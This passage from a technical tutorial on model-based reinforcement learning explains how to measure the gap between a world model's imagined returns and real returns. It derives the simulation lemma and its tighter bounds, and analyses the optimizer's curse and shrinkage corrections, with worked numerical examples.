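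Cutting imagined episodes short can also make learning fail, even when the dynamics are perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this on a plane where each action moves the agent and the learner has the exact transition rule. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the imagined ones stop after 10. Some states occur only at the end of these rollouts, so training uses their estimated values without ever correcting them, and the estimates explode. Correcting the values at those states alone solves the problem. A tester who finds a huge gap should therefore repeat the training with the true simulator, if there is one, before blaming the learned dynamics.

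### What to compare under replanning

A replanning agent carries out only a small part of each plan. Three comparisons remain possible, and they answer different questions.

- **Plan executed whole.** The tester runs the entire plan from its original start state, as Cai and colleagues did. This measures the error in the prediction itself.
- **Plan against later earnings.** The tester compares each plan's predicted return with what the replanning agent actually earned from that moment on. This shows whether the planner's score is a good forecast for the complete system.
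- **Replanning inside the model.** The tester lets the planner act in the world model as if it were the environment, replanning at every imagined step, and compares the total with a real episode. This treats planner and model together as one policy and gives both returns the same meaning. It is expensive, since an episode of 500 decisions with 1,000 rollouts each takes 500,000 rollouts.

The first two methods can give very different results. If a plan's predicted return is 10, and the agent earns 4 by executing the whole plan but 8 by replanning as it goes, the gap is 6 by the first method and 2 by the second. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the second gap is smaller because the agent used new observations to correct its course.

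### Reference policies

An optimized policy's gap between imagined and real return could come from model errors that affect every policy. To check, the tester should also measure the gap, from the same start states, for policies that were not optimized in the model. Examples are the policy that collected the data, a hand-written controller, and the weak-to-strong anchor policies that Yu and colleagues recommend.

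| Policy | Imagined return | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized in the model | 10.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Reference group, average | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | | | 2.0 |

The model overestimates return by 0.5 in general, and by a further 2.0 for the optimized policy. The extra 2.0 needs its own confidence interval. For each start state, the tester subtracts the average reference gap from the optimized policy's gap, then averages these differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 over 50 start states, the interval is about 1.1 to 2.9. It applies to one trained model and one optimized policy, not to a training method.

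The 2.0 is evidence that optimization widened the gap, but it is not an exact measure of that effect. The optimized policy may also move faster than the reference policies or reach objects they never touch, and the model may predict such behaviour badly whichever policy produces it. The optimized policy also earns more, so if the model overstated all returns by 10%, which would fit the reference group, its gap would be 0.8 instead of 0.5 without any exploitation. A different reference group would also give a different result.

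Measuring the gap for a strong policy trained elsewhere, for example in the true simulator, helps identify the cause. If that policy's gap in this model is 1.5, the model's ordinary errors on skilled behaviour could explain much of the 2.5. If its gap is 0.5, the model handles skilled behaviour well, and exploitation is the more likely explanation. The comparison is inexact because the two policies won't visit exactly the same states.

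Reference gaps can also be negative. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, took a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner on Dog Run, a simulated running task, and used its value function to estimate the returns of a much stronger policy from another agent. The value function badly underestimated those returns and gave nearly the same value to every episode, probably because its training data included no behaviour that good. In a model like this, an optimized policy could have a gap close to zero because general underestimation cancels the overestimation caused by optimization, and only the reference group would reveal this.

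### Reading the gap with the real return

Neither number is enough by itself. In the table, the best available policy earns 10 and the agent earns 5 without the model.

| Gap | Real return | Example: imagined, real | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | 9.5, 9 | The model supports good choices and its forecasts are usable |
| Small | Low | 1, 1 | The model is too pessimistic or trivial to help |
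| Large | High | 15, 9 | The forecasts are too optimistic, but the choices are good |
| Large | Low | 15, 2 | Optimization has probably exploited errors |

Models shouldn't be ranked by their gap, because a model can have a small gap and still lead to poor performance. For example, a model that predicts zero reward for everything gives the planner no basis for choosing between actions. If the agent then earns no reward, the gap is zero. Spieler and Behnke found a less extreme case on Dog Run, where TD-MPC2 without its planner had small value errors but performed worse than the versions that planned.

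The third case is like the model that rated all three routes 4 too high and still led the robot to the best one. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the absolute error of the planner's score on a task in which a simulated human figure has to stand. The error was about ten times larger for TD-MPC2 (41.2) than for MR.Q (4.0), yet adding the planner raised TD-MPC2's return by 234 and lowered MR.Q's by 757.

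The VizDoom policy trained at the lowest temperature belongs in the fourth case. In that case, the next step is to take the episodes with the largest gaps and find when the imagined and real versions diverge.

Whether a gap is large depends on the decision. If two candidate policies have predicted returns of 9 and 8, an error of 0.2 in each can't change their ranking, but an error of 3 could easily reverse it. Similarly, a real return is high if it clearly beats the agent's return without the model.

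### Dream-MPC on Acrobot

Published measurements of the gap are uncommon, and two from 2026 show how much the set-up matters. In May, Spieler and Behnke introduced Dream-MPC, which takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts them in the direction that raises their predicted return. They checked for model exploitation on the pendulum task Acrobot Swingup, with three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed. They subtracted the predicted return from the actual return, so a positive value means the prediction was pessimistic.

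They describe the differences as "quite small" and conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the short prediction horizon kept errors from building up and that replanning compensated for some of them. They also warn that models of other environments may be less accurate.

The real return on this task was low. In the Dreamer world model experiments that this measurement accompanies, Dream-MPC averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000, and Dreamer's own policy got 134. Good agreement at such a low return is closer to the second case in the table than to the first. Without a reference group, it is also hard to tell whether optimization added nothing to the gap or general pessimism hid its effect.

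### Four planners with the same optimism

The second measurement, from November, compares several planners in the same models. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained world models on recorded data from a simulated robot that has to reach goals without entering hazards. The episode ends if the robot touches one. CEM and MPPI both search by sampling candidate plans, but MPPI gives better candidates more weight. Successive convex programming (SCP) instead improves one plan by solving a series of simpler approximations to the planning problem. Younger tested SCP alone and with a starting plan from a small MPPI search.

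SCP follows the model's gradients, so it might be especially prone to choosing plans that exploit the model's errors. To test this, Younger compared the predicted return of each plan, including a terminal value, with the discounted return the agent received from that step on (the second of the three comparisons under replanning). With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 299 steps away carry less than 5% of the total weight, so Younger used only steps at least 299 steps from the end of the episode.

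| Planning horizon | Gap, range across planners | Real return of SCP with MPPI start, minus MPPI | Minus CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 | +0.65 | +0.93 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 | +1.13 | +0.98 |

Every planner's imagined return exceeded its real return by about 2, and the choice of planner made little difference to this gap. At 30 steps, SCP with a sampled start had a gap only 0.02 to 0.05 larger than the samplers' gaps, and the intervals for these differences included zero. But it earned about 1 more in real return, with intervals that excluded zero, so comparing only the gaps would have missed this difference in performance.

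An optimism of 2 is large here, because SCP with a sampled start collected an average total reward of 2.26 per episode, which is less than the gap at 30 steps. Younger attributes the optimism to the terminal value, which was trained to estimate the return of the better actions in the data instead of the average ones. That would affect all the planners alike, which matches the results.

The gap also rose with the horizon, but the horizon may not be the cause, because each horizon used different world models. The 10-step figure combines six models and two tasks, while the others each come from one model and one task.

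Excluding the last 299 steps of each episode may have made the gap look smaller than it was. Episodes end at the first violation, so the exclusion removes the steps just before one, when a plan's forecast is likely to be least accurate. About two thirds of the violations in the 10-step tests happened within the first 300 steps, and those episodes contribute almost nothing to the average. Younger could have included them by counting the rewards after a violation as zero.

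Younger concludes that there is no evidence that SCP exploits the model more than sampling does, and the data support this. All four planners may still exploit it, because each optimizes in the model. One could test this by running the policy that collected the data, or a hand-written controller, and comparing the model's forecasts with the real returns. This would show how much of the gap remains without optimization.

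## How large the gap can be for a given model error: the simulation lemma

A measured return gap applies to one model and one policy. The simulation lemma bounds the gap for every policy, given the largest error the model can make in a single step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the best possible version of the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and compare it with the classic one.

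### The statement

The lemma compares a real environment with a model that has the same states, actions and discount γ. All rewards, real and predicted, lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The other symbols are:

- V(s) is the expected real return of a policy π from state s, and V̂(s) is its imagined return from there.
- R(s,a) and R̂(s,a) are the real and predicted rewards for action a in state s.
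- P(s′|s,a) and P̂(s′|s,a) are the real and predicted probabilities that s′ comes next.
- ε_R is the largest difference between R and R̂ at any state and action.
- ε_T is the largest L1 distance between P and P̂ at any state and action. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states.

For example, suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.90 and to state B with probability 0.10, but the model predicts 0.89 and 0.11. The L1 distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

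The lemma holds for every policy and every starting state:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The return gap is the average of V̂(s) − V(s) over the starting states, so it obeys the same limit in either direction.

### Proof by one-step recursion

The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of whatever follows. With R(s) and P(s′|s) averaged over the policy's choice of action,

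V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′),

and the same equation holds for the model with hats on every term. Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s)V(s′), splits the difference into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Let D be the largest value of |V − V̂| over all states.

1. The first part is at most ε_R.
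2. In the second part, the differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). After subtracting the midpoint, no value is further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero. The second part is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The third part is γ times an average of value differences, so it is at most γD.

Since this is true of every state, including the one with the largest difference,

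D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The proof also shows why 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the transition term. One factor arises because a single wrong transition can lose the agent all the reward it would have collected afterwards, and the other because the model can make such an error at every step. An error in a predicted reward affects only that reward, so the reward term has one factor.

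### A tighter bound from overlapping distributions

The recursion counts the same model error more than once. It adds ε_T of misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap.

The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. With ε_T = 0.02, the real and predicted next-state distributions always overlap by at least 0.99. Each step preserves at least 99% of the remaining overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least 0.99ᵗ. After 100 steps it is at least 0.366. Adding up the L1 distances would give a bound of 2 after 100 steps, which allows no overlap at all, and a bound of 4 after 200 steps, although the L1 distance can never exceed 2.

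Where the two distributions overlap, the agent is in the same state in both worlds, and the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere, the worst case is that it earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. If o is the overlap at step t, the expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most (1 − o) + oε_R. Substituting the smallest possible overlap, (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, and adding up the discounted steps gives

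|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds when the rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.02.

| γ | Largest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.9 the two bounds are nearly equal. At γ = 0.99 the classic bound is almost as large as the largest possible gap, and at γ = 0.999 it is ten times larger. Lobel and Parr note that the classic bound becomes especially loose once ε_T exceeds 1 − γ. For very small errors, it is still the best bound that is linear in ε_R and ε_T. For example, if ε_T is 0.002 at γ = 0.99, the classic bound is 9.9 and the other is 9.0.

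### Two states that reach the bound

Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be tightened without more assumptions, because they found a case where the gap equals it. For example, a machine is either working, which earns 1 per step, or broken, which earns 0. A working machine never breaks in reality, but in the model it breaks with probability ε_T/2 = 0.01 at each step and stays broken. The L1 distance ε_T is 0.02 because the model's probability of "working" is 0.01 too low and its probability of "broken" is 0.01 too high.

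With γ = 0.99, the real return from a working machine is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The imagined return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25, so the gap is 49.75. The small chance of breaking acts like a stronger discount, 0.9801 instead of 0.99, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

This model is too pessimistic, so its return gap is −49.75. If we swapped the two worlds, so that real machines break and imagined ones don't, the gap would be +49.75. The lemma gives the same bound in both cases because it limits only the absolute value of the gap.

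### Why regret can be twice as large

The lemma also limits the regret of a policy trained in the model, through the regret identity from the three-route example. Let π be the policy that is optimal in the model, π⋆ the one that is optimal in reality, and B the limit that the lemma gives:

Regret = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The first and last brackets each compare the real and imagined returns of a single policy, so each is at most B. The middle bracket is zero or negative because no policy has a higher imagined return than π. The regret is therefore at most 2B. If the search instead finds a policy whose imagined return is δ below the model's optimum, the middle bracket can be as large as δ and the bound becomes 2B + δ.

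When ε_T = 0.02, the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The tight bound then limits regret to 1.65 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, but to 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, which is practically no guarantee.

The factor of two can't be dropped in general. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two actions. The real rewards are 0.2 and 0, and the model predicts 0.1 for both, so each prediction is off by 0.1. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing the second action, it loses 0.2, twice the prediction error. The loss can be this large only if the model underrates the best action and overrates the chosen one, both by the maximum error.

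### The error must hold everywhere

The lemma's main weakness in practice is that ε_R and ε_T are defined as the largest errors, so the limit has to hold at every state and action the optimizer might reach. Training and validation measure average error over recorded data. Luo and colleagues point out that a limit on the largest error is hard to achieve and even to assess. If a model is perfect on 999 of 1,000 recorded transitions and completely wrong on the other, its average L1 distance is 0.002, but ε_T is 2. A policy that keeps returning to that transition incurs an error of 2 each time.

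One remedy is to account for the difference between the data and the policy in the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) does this with a coverage constant κ. In a simplified form, κ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the data. The model's average error under the policy is then at most κ times its average error over the data.

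In the three-route example, the third route made up 2% of the data and the planner chose it every time, so κ was 1/0.02 = 50. The average error over the data was 0.1, and the error on the chosen route was exactly κ times that, 50 × 0.1 = 5. If a policy can reach states that are not in the data, κ is infinite and, as Dann and colleagues stress, the guarantee is void.

### Average error plus a penalty for departing from the data

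Another remedy is to limit how far the new policy may depart from the one that collected the data. *When to Trust Your Model* proves a bound of this kind using total variation, which is half the L1 distance. Let ε_m be the model's average total variation error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the worst time step. Let ε_π be the largest total variation between the action choices of the two policies in any state. For rewards of at most 1,

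J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4ε_π/(1 − γ).

The proof uses the data-collecting policy, π_D, as an intermediate point of comparison. It first compares π with π_D in the real environment, where only the policies differ. It then compares π_D in the real environment with π in the model, where both the policies and the transitions differ. Because the policies differ both times, the proof counts the penalty for π departing from π_D twice.

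Developers can estimate the model error in this bound from held-out data, but the bound can exceed the largest possible return. Suppose ε_m is again 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so the largest possible return is 10. If the policy has not changed, the imagined return can be too high by at most 1.8. If the policy shifts 5% of its action probability in some state, the limit rises to 21.8. It passes 10 once the shift exceeds about 2%. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 even for an unchanged policy, and the largest possible return is 100.

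The problem is worse when the planner always picks a single best action. If the data-collecting policy drew its actions from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve over motor commands, its probability of picking exactly that action was zero, so ε_π is 1 however similar the two behaviours look.

Luo and colleagues give a version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which likelihood training minimizes up to a constant. If k_m is the average divergence between real and predicted transitions, and k_π the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, then

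|V − V̂| ≤ (√2·γ√k_m + 2√2·√k_π)/(1 − γ)².

The square roots mean that training has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the model's part of the bound.

These penalties assume that predictions can become as bad as possible wherever the new policy differs from the old one. Real models often generalize better. *When to Trust Your Model* tracked model error during policy optimization and found that it rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data. The paper also derives a bound for imagined rollouts of k steps that start from real states. This bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The theory supports short rollouts, which the paper's algorithm uses, only after the paper replaces the assumed penalty with one based on measured generalization.

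### Finite horizons

Many planning tests use a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. The same recursion then gives

|V − V̂| ≤ Hε_R + H(H − 1)ε_T/4.

With exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the limit on the gap is 0.1 for a 5-step plan and 1.05 for a 15-step plan. For 100 steps it is 49.5, or 36.6 with the overlap argument. The largest possible returns are 5, 15 and 100, so the limit grows from 2% of the largest possible return to more than a third of it. A planner that adds a terminal value needs a separate limit for the error in that value.

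The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma in two parts. The first bounds the difference between real and imagined returns by the distance between the distributions of real and imagined whole trajectories. The second breaks that difference into errors at each time step. The first part is more general, because if the two distributions are the same, the returns are equal under any reward function that depends on the trajectories.

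If the only reward comes at the end, the limit grows with H instead of H². Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove this for agents that write machine-learning programs. Running a program can take hours, so such an agent may use a language model to predict the results and run only the most promising candidate. Lee and colleagues treat a run as H stages followed by a score between 0 and 1. If ε_sim is the largest total variation error at any stage and ε_eval the largest error in scoring the final result, then

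|predicted score − expected real score| ≤ min(1, Hε_sim) + ε_eval,

and the regret is at most twice that.

With ten stages and ε_sim = 0.01, the drift in the simulated run adds up to at most 0.10. Adding ε_eval = 0.02, the predicted score is off by at most 0.12, so the regret is at most 0.24. If the best program's expected score exceeds the second-best program's by more than 0.24, the agent is certain to choose the best one. The drift counts only once here because there is only one score. If there were a reward at every stage, the accumulated drift would add error to each reward, which is where H² comes from.

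The same reasoning applies to a robot that succeeds or fails at the end of an episode. A total variation error of 0.01 per step limits the gap in success rate to 15 percentage points after 15 steps and 100 points after 100 steps. The overlap argument lowers the 100-step limit to 63 points, which is still too loose to be useful.

Lee and colleagues use their result to argue for predicting the better program without simulating the run, because the upper limit on a direct score's error has no term that grows with H. But a direct predictor can still have a large error, since the argument only compares upper limits. Their model picked the better of two programs in 79.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models, but only their model had trained on the results of 5,000 executed pairs. Before that training it scored 54.5%, so the experiment is stronger evidence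 that training on real results helps than that long simulations add error.

### Which errors matter

The lemma is more useful for guiding design than for estimating the gap numerically. Long horizons amplify transition errors much more than reward errors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reward term by 10 and the transition term by 110. A team that can't improve its model can still lower the bound by shortening the horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to derive a horizon within which planning is safe, in a sense the paper defines.

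An exact identity behind the lemma shows which errors create the gap. In the finite-horizon form that Zhu and colleagues use,

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₜ E[ R − R̂ + Σ (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁ ].

The average E is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment at step t, and V̂ₜ₊₁ is the imagined return from the next state onwards. A model error therefore matters only if the policy reaches the states and actions where it occurs and the next states that the model confuses have different imagined returns. Errors can also cancel, because the terms can be positive or negative. The lemma loses this information by replacing each term with its largest possible size.

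In the machine example, with discounting included, each step contributes 0.99 × 0.01 × 50.25 = 0.4975, and an effective horizon of 100 steps brings the total to 49.75. If a broken machine still earned 0.9 per step, the transition error would be the same and the lemma's limit would stay at 49.75. The actual difference in returns would fall to a tenth of that, 4.975, because a breakdown would lose only a tenth as much reward.

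Zhu and colleagues prove two consequences that rule out any simple accuracy threshold. An arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions if their real values are close enough. A model can also have every transition completely wrong and still give every policy its correct value, as with value-equivalent models.

A tester with real runs of the policy can also use the identity to find which steps contribute most to the gap. At each real step, the tester subtracts the predicted reward from the real one, adds V̂ at the real next state, and subtracts the average of V̂ over the model's predicted next states. The tester then averages the results for each step across runs. With enough runs, these averages add up to J(π) − Ĵ(π), and the steps with the largest averages contribute most to the gap. Estimating V̂ takes extra rollouts in the model, and the result applies only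 to the policy that produced the runs.

### Why it seldom certifies a large neural model

In principle, the lemma can guarantee that a new policy is better than a baseline before anyone runs the new policy on a robot, which is when a guarantee would be most useful. The new policy is better in reality if its imagined return exceeds the baseline's by more than the sum of the two policies' error limits. At γ = 0.9 with ε_T = 0.02, an imagined improvement of more than 1.65 out of 10 would be enough.

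It is hard to prove that the errors are small enough. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, even the tight bound requires the model to misplace no more than about 1/1,900 of the probability at every state and action. Zhu and colleagues calculate how many real samples are sufficient for such a proof in a finite world. For 16 states, 4 actions and 12 steps, their formula gives about 684,000 samples of each state–action pair to certify a true advantage of 1 out of 12 with 95% confidence, even if the model is perfect. Halving the advantage quadruples the number. A smaller sample might be enough in a particular case, but a robot's camera can produce far too many different images to test each one.

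Total variation is also a poor measure for continuous states. If a block stops at 50.0 cm and the model predicts exactly 50.1 cm, the two distributions have no overlap, so ε_T is 2 and the tight bound at γ = 0.9 is 9 out of 10. Dann and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, here 0.1 cm. If the imagined value changes by at most 0.5 per centimetre and no prediction is off by more than 0.1 cm, the gap is at most 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.45. This works only where values change smoothly, which they may not do near the edge of a table, where a millimetre's difference in position can make the block fall.

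The lemma compares real and predicted distributions over the same states, so it doesn't directly apply to models that predict compact codes. Zhu and colleagues show that the codes can serve as states if the policy sees nothing else, but the model error then has to include the effect of any differences the encoder fails to distinguish. A low prediction loss on recorded codes doesn't rule out error from this source.

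For large models, they therefore set a statistical allowance based on how wrong the model was about earlier comparisons between two courses of action. They accept a new comparison only if its predicted advantage exceeds this allowance. The guarantee covers a stated share of comparisons, not all, and assumes that new comparisons are drawn the same way as the earlier ones. An optimizer that searches for the highest predicted advantage can break that assumption.

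## Why the best-looking plan disappoints: the optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest imagined return usually earns less than the model predicted, even if the model has no overall tendency to overestimate. This happens because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a 2006 paper for decision analysts, who estimate what projects are worth before recommending one. The curse concerns the average gap between imagined and real return, whereas the simulation lemma limits the gap in the worst case.

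### The proof

Suppose a planner compares a fixed list of plans, where plan i has a real return vᵢ and an imagined return Vᵢ. The imagined returns are unbiased if each Vᵢ equals vᵢ on average over many repetitions with fresh errors. For a world model, a repetition means training a new model on a new sample of data.

Let w be the plan with the highest imagined return and b the plan with the highest real return. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with one chain of inequalities:

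V_w − v_w ≥ V_w − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The first step holds because no plan has a higher real return than b, and the second because no plan has a higher imagined return than w. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed plan, so it averages zero. The left-hand side is the chosen plan's return gap. It is never smaller than the right-hand side, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever some other plan's estimate has a chance of exceeding the best plan's.

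The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors, but it does require a list of plans that doesn't depend on the errors.

### Three options worth nothing

In the 2006 paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is 0.85σ.

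The regret here is zero, because no option was better than the one chosen. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the disappointment itself.)

The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56σ for two options, 1.03σ for four, 1.54σ for ten, about 2σ for thirty, 2.9σ for 300, and 3.8σ for 9,000, the number of rollouts in a large CEM search. Papers often approximate it as σ√(2 ln n), which is somewhat too high at these sizes, giving 3.4σ for 300 options.

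Disappointment shrinks when the true values differ widely, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. Figure 3 of the 2006 paper illustrates this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a simulation error made the disappointment look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction with new values.

| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
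|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. At Δ = 1 they understate the disappointment by more than half.

### Shared errors

The disappointment is also smaller when all options share the same error. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overstatement is zero.

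More generally, if any two errors have correlation ρ, the disappointment among equally good options is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors. This reduction can be large for world models. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 candidates from each starting state and compared their predicted and true costs. An error shared by all candidates from the same state accounted for 35% to 83% of the error variance. If the rest of the error were independent across candidates, selection would cause 41% to 81% as much disappointment as it would with fully independent errors of the same total spread.

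A shared error can still create a return gap, but selection doesn't cause that gap, and reference policies would reveal it.

### Three hundred candidate plans

Suppose a planner considers 300 independent plans whose real returns have mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, and the model's errors are independent of those returns, with standard deviation σ = 1. The imagined returns then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of 300 is on average 2.88 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's imagined return averages 1.41 × 2.88 ≈ 4.1. Real differences between plans and model errors contribute equally to the spread of imagined returns, so the winner's real return averages half its imagined return, or about 2.0.

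The planner is still useful. A random candidate would earn 0 on average, so choosing with the model gains 2.0. The best of the 300 would earn 2.9, so the regret is about 0.8, much less than the return gap of 2.0.

The table varies the number of candidates and the two standard deviations. (The figures are rounded separately.)

| Candidates | τ, real returns | σ, errors | Promised | Delivered | Return gap |
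|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 2 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 |

Considering thirty times as many candidate plans raises the gap from 2.0 to 2.7, while doubling the errors raises it to 5.1. Larger errors also reduce the chosen plan's real return, because the choice depends more on luck.

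Jia and colleagues prove an upper limit on expected regret, the average loss from choosing by predicted cost. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the limit for N fixed candidates is 2σ√(2 log N). In the example this gives 6.8, far above the actual 0.8, so the limit is a poor estimate of the regret itself.

Jia and colleagues' results on Meta-World show what happens when errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. The planner ranked a successful action sequence above a failed one 94% of the time when its cost was computed from the images that actually resulted, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the cost was computed from predicted images. Instead of choosing one sequence, they then retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's current and goal positions and executed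 their average, without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among retrieved sequences. Averaging also cancels some of the differences between demonstrations, so avoiding the curse may explain only part of the improvement.

### Why CEM departs from the formula

CEM uses the results of each round to choose the next candidates, so after the first round, most of them are variations on a few sequences. A model tends to make similar errors about similar sequences. A search with 9,000 candidates therefore has far fewer than 9,000 independent chances of a lucky error, which reduces the disappointment.

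But CEM also shifts its sampling towards plans that the model overrates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that other optimizers can do the same.

For example, suppose there are ten groups of similar plans, all equally good. The model makes the same error about every plan in a group, and the errors of different groups are independent with standard deviation 1. CEM tries one plan from each group, picks the best-scoring group, and draws its next 300 candidates from it. All 300 are overrated by the highest of the ten errors, which averages 1.54. This is less than the 2.9 average for the highest of 300 independent errors, but comparing the winner with the other candidates wouldn't reveal it, because they are all overrated equally.

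The proof of the curse therefore doesn't directly cover CEM, and Jia and colleagues treat their formulas as predictions to test, not as guarantees. One test is how the choice changes as candidates are added. Lu and colleagues drew candidates from CEM's last round and found that adding more soon stopped improving the choice when they scored predicted outcomes, but kept improving it when they scored true outcomes. This fits the curse, since the true outcomes of last-round candidates differ little, and adding more mostly creates more chances for an error to make one look better than it is.

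A tester can also measure the return gap at several search budgets. If the gap grows with the budget, selection is probably contributing to it. If the gap hardly changes, errors shared by all the plans may matter more, as they probably did for Younger's four planners.

### Shrinking the forecast

The 2006 paper's remedy is to treat the estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. Let m be the average real return of the candidates. The corrected forecast moves the imagined return V part of the way back to m:

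corrected forecast = m + α(V − m)

To find the best α, write V = v + e, where e is the model's error. The error in the corrected forecast is then αe − (1 − α)(v − m). If e has mean zero and is independent of v, the average squared error is

α²σ² + (1 − α)²τ².

This is smallest when ασ² = (1 − α)τ², which gives

α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the example, τ and σ are equal, so α is 1/2 and the forecast falls from 4.1 to 2.0, the plan's average real return. If real returns and errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The corrected forecast is then the average real return of all plans with that imagined return. This holds for every V, so picking the plan with the highest V can't make the corrected forecast too high on average.

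If every plan has the same m and α, the correction fixes the forecast but doesn't change how the plans rank, so the robot executes the same one.

Which plan to choose can change when some imagined returns are more uncertain than others. Suppose m = 5 and τ = 2. A familiar plan has an imagined return of 8 with σ = 1, and an unfamiliar one has an imagined return of 9 with σ = 3.

- For the familiar plan, α = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the corrected forecast is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4.
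- For the unfamiliar plan, α = 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31, and the corrected forecast is 5 + 0.31 × 4 = 6.2.

The unfamiliar plan looked better at first, but the familiar one is the better choice.

### Where the prior comes from

The correction works only if m, τ and σ are roughly right, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these distributions. If a tester in the 300-plan example assumed σ was 0.5 when it was actually 1, α would be 0.8 and the forecast would still be about 1.2 too high. Selection can make such mistakes worse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods are arguably especially sensitive to the prior in this situation, and proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce the problem.

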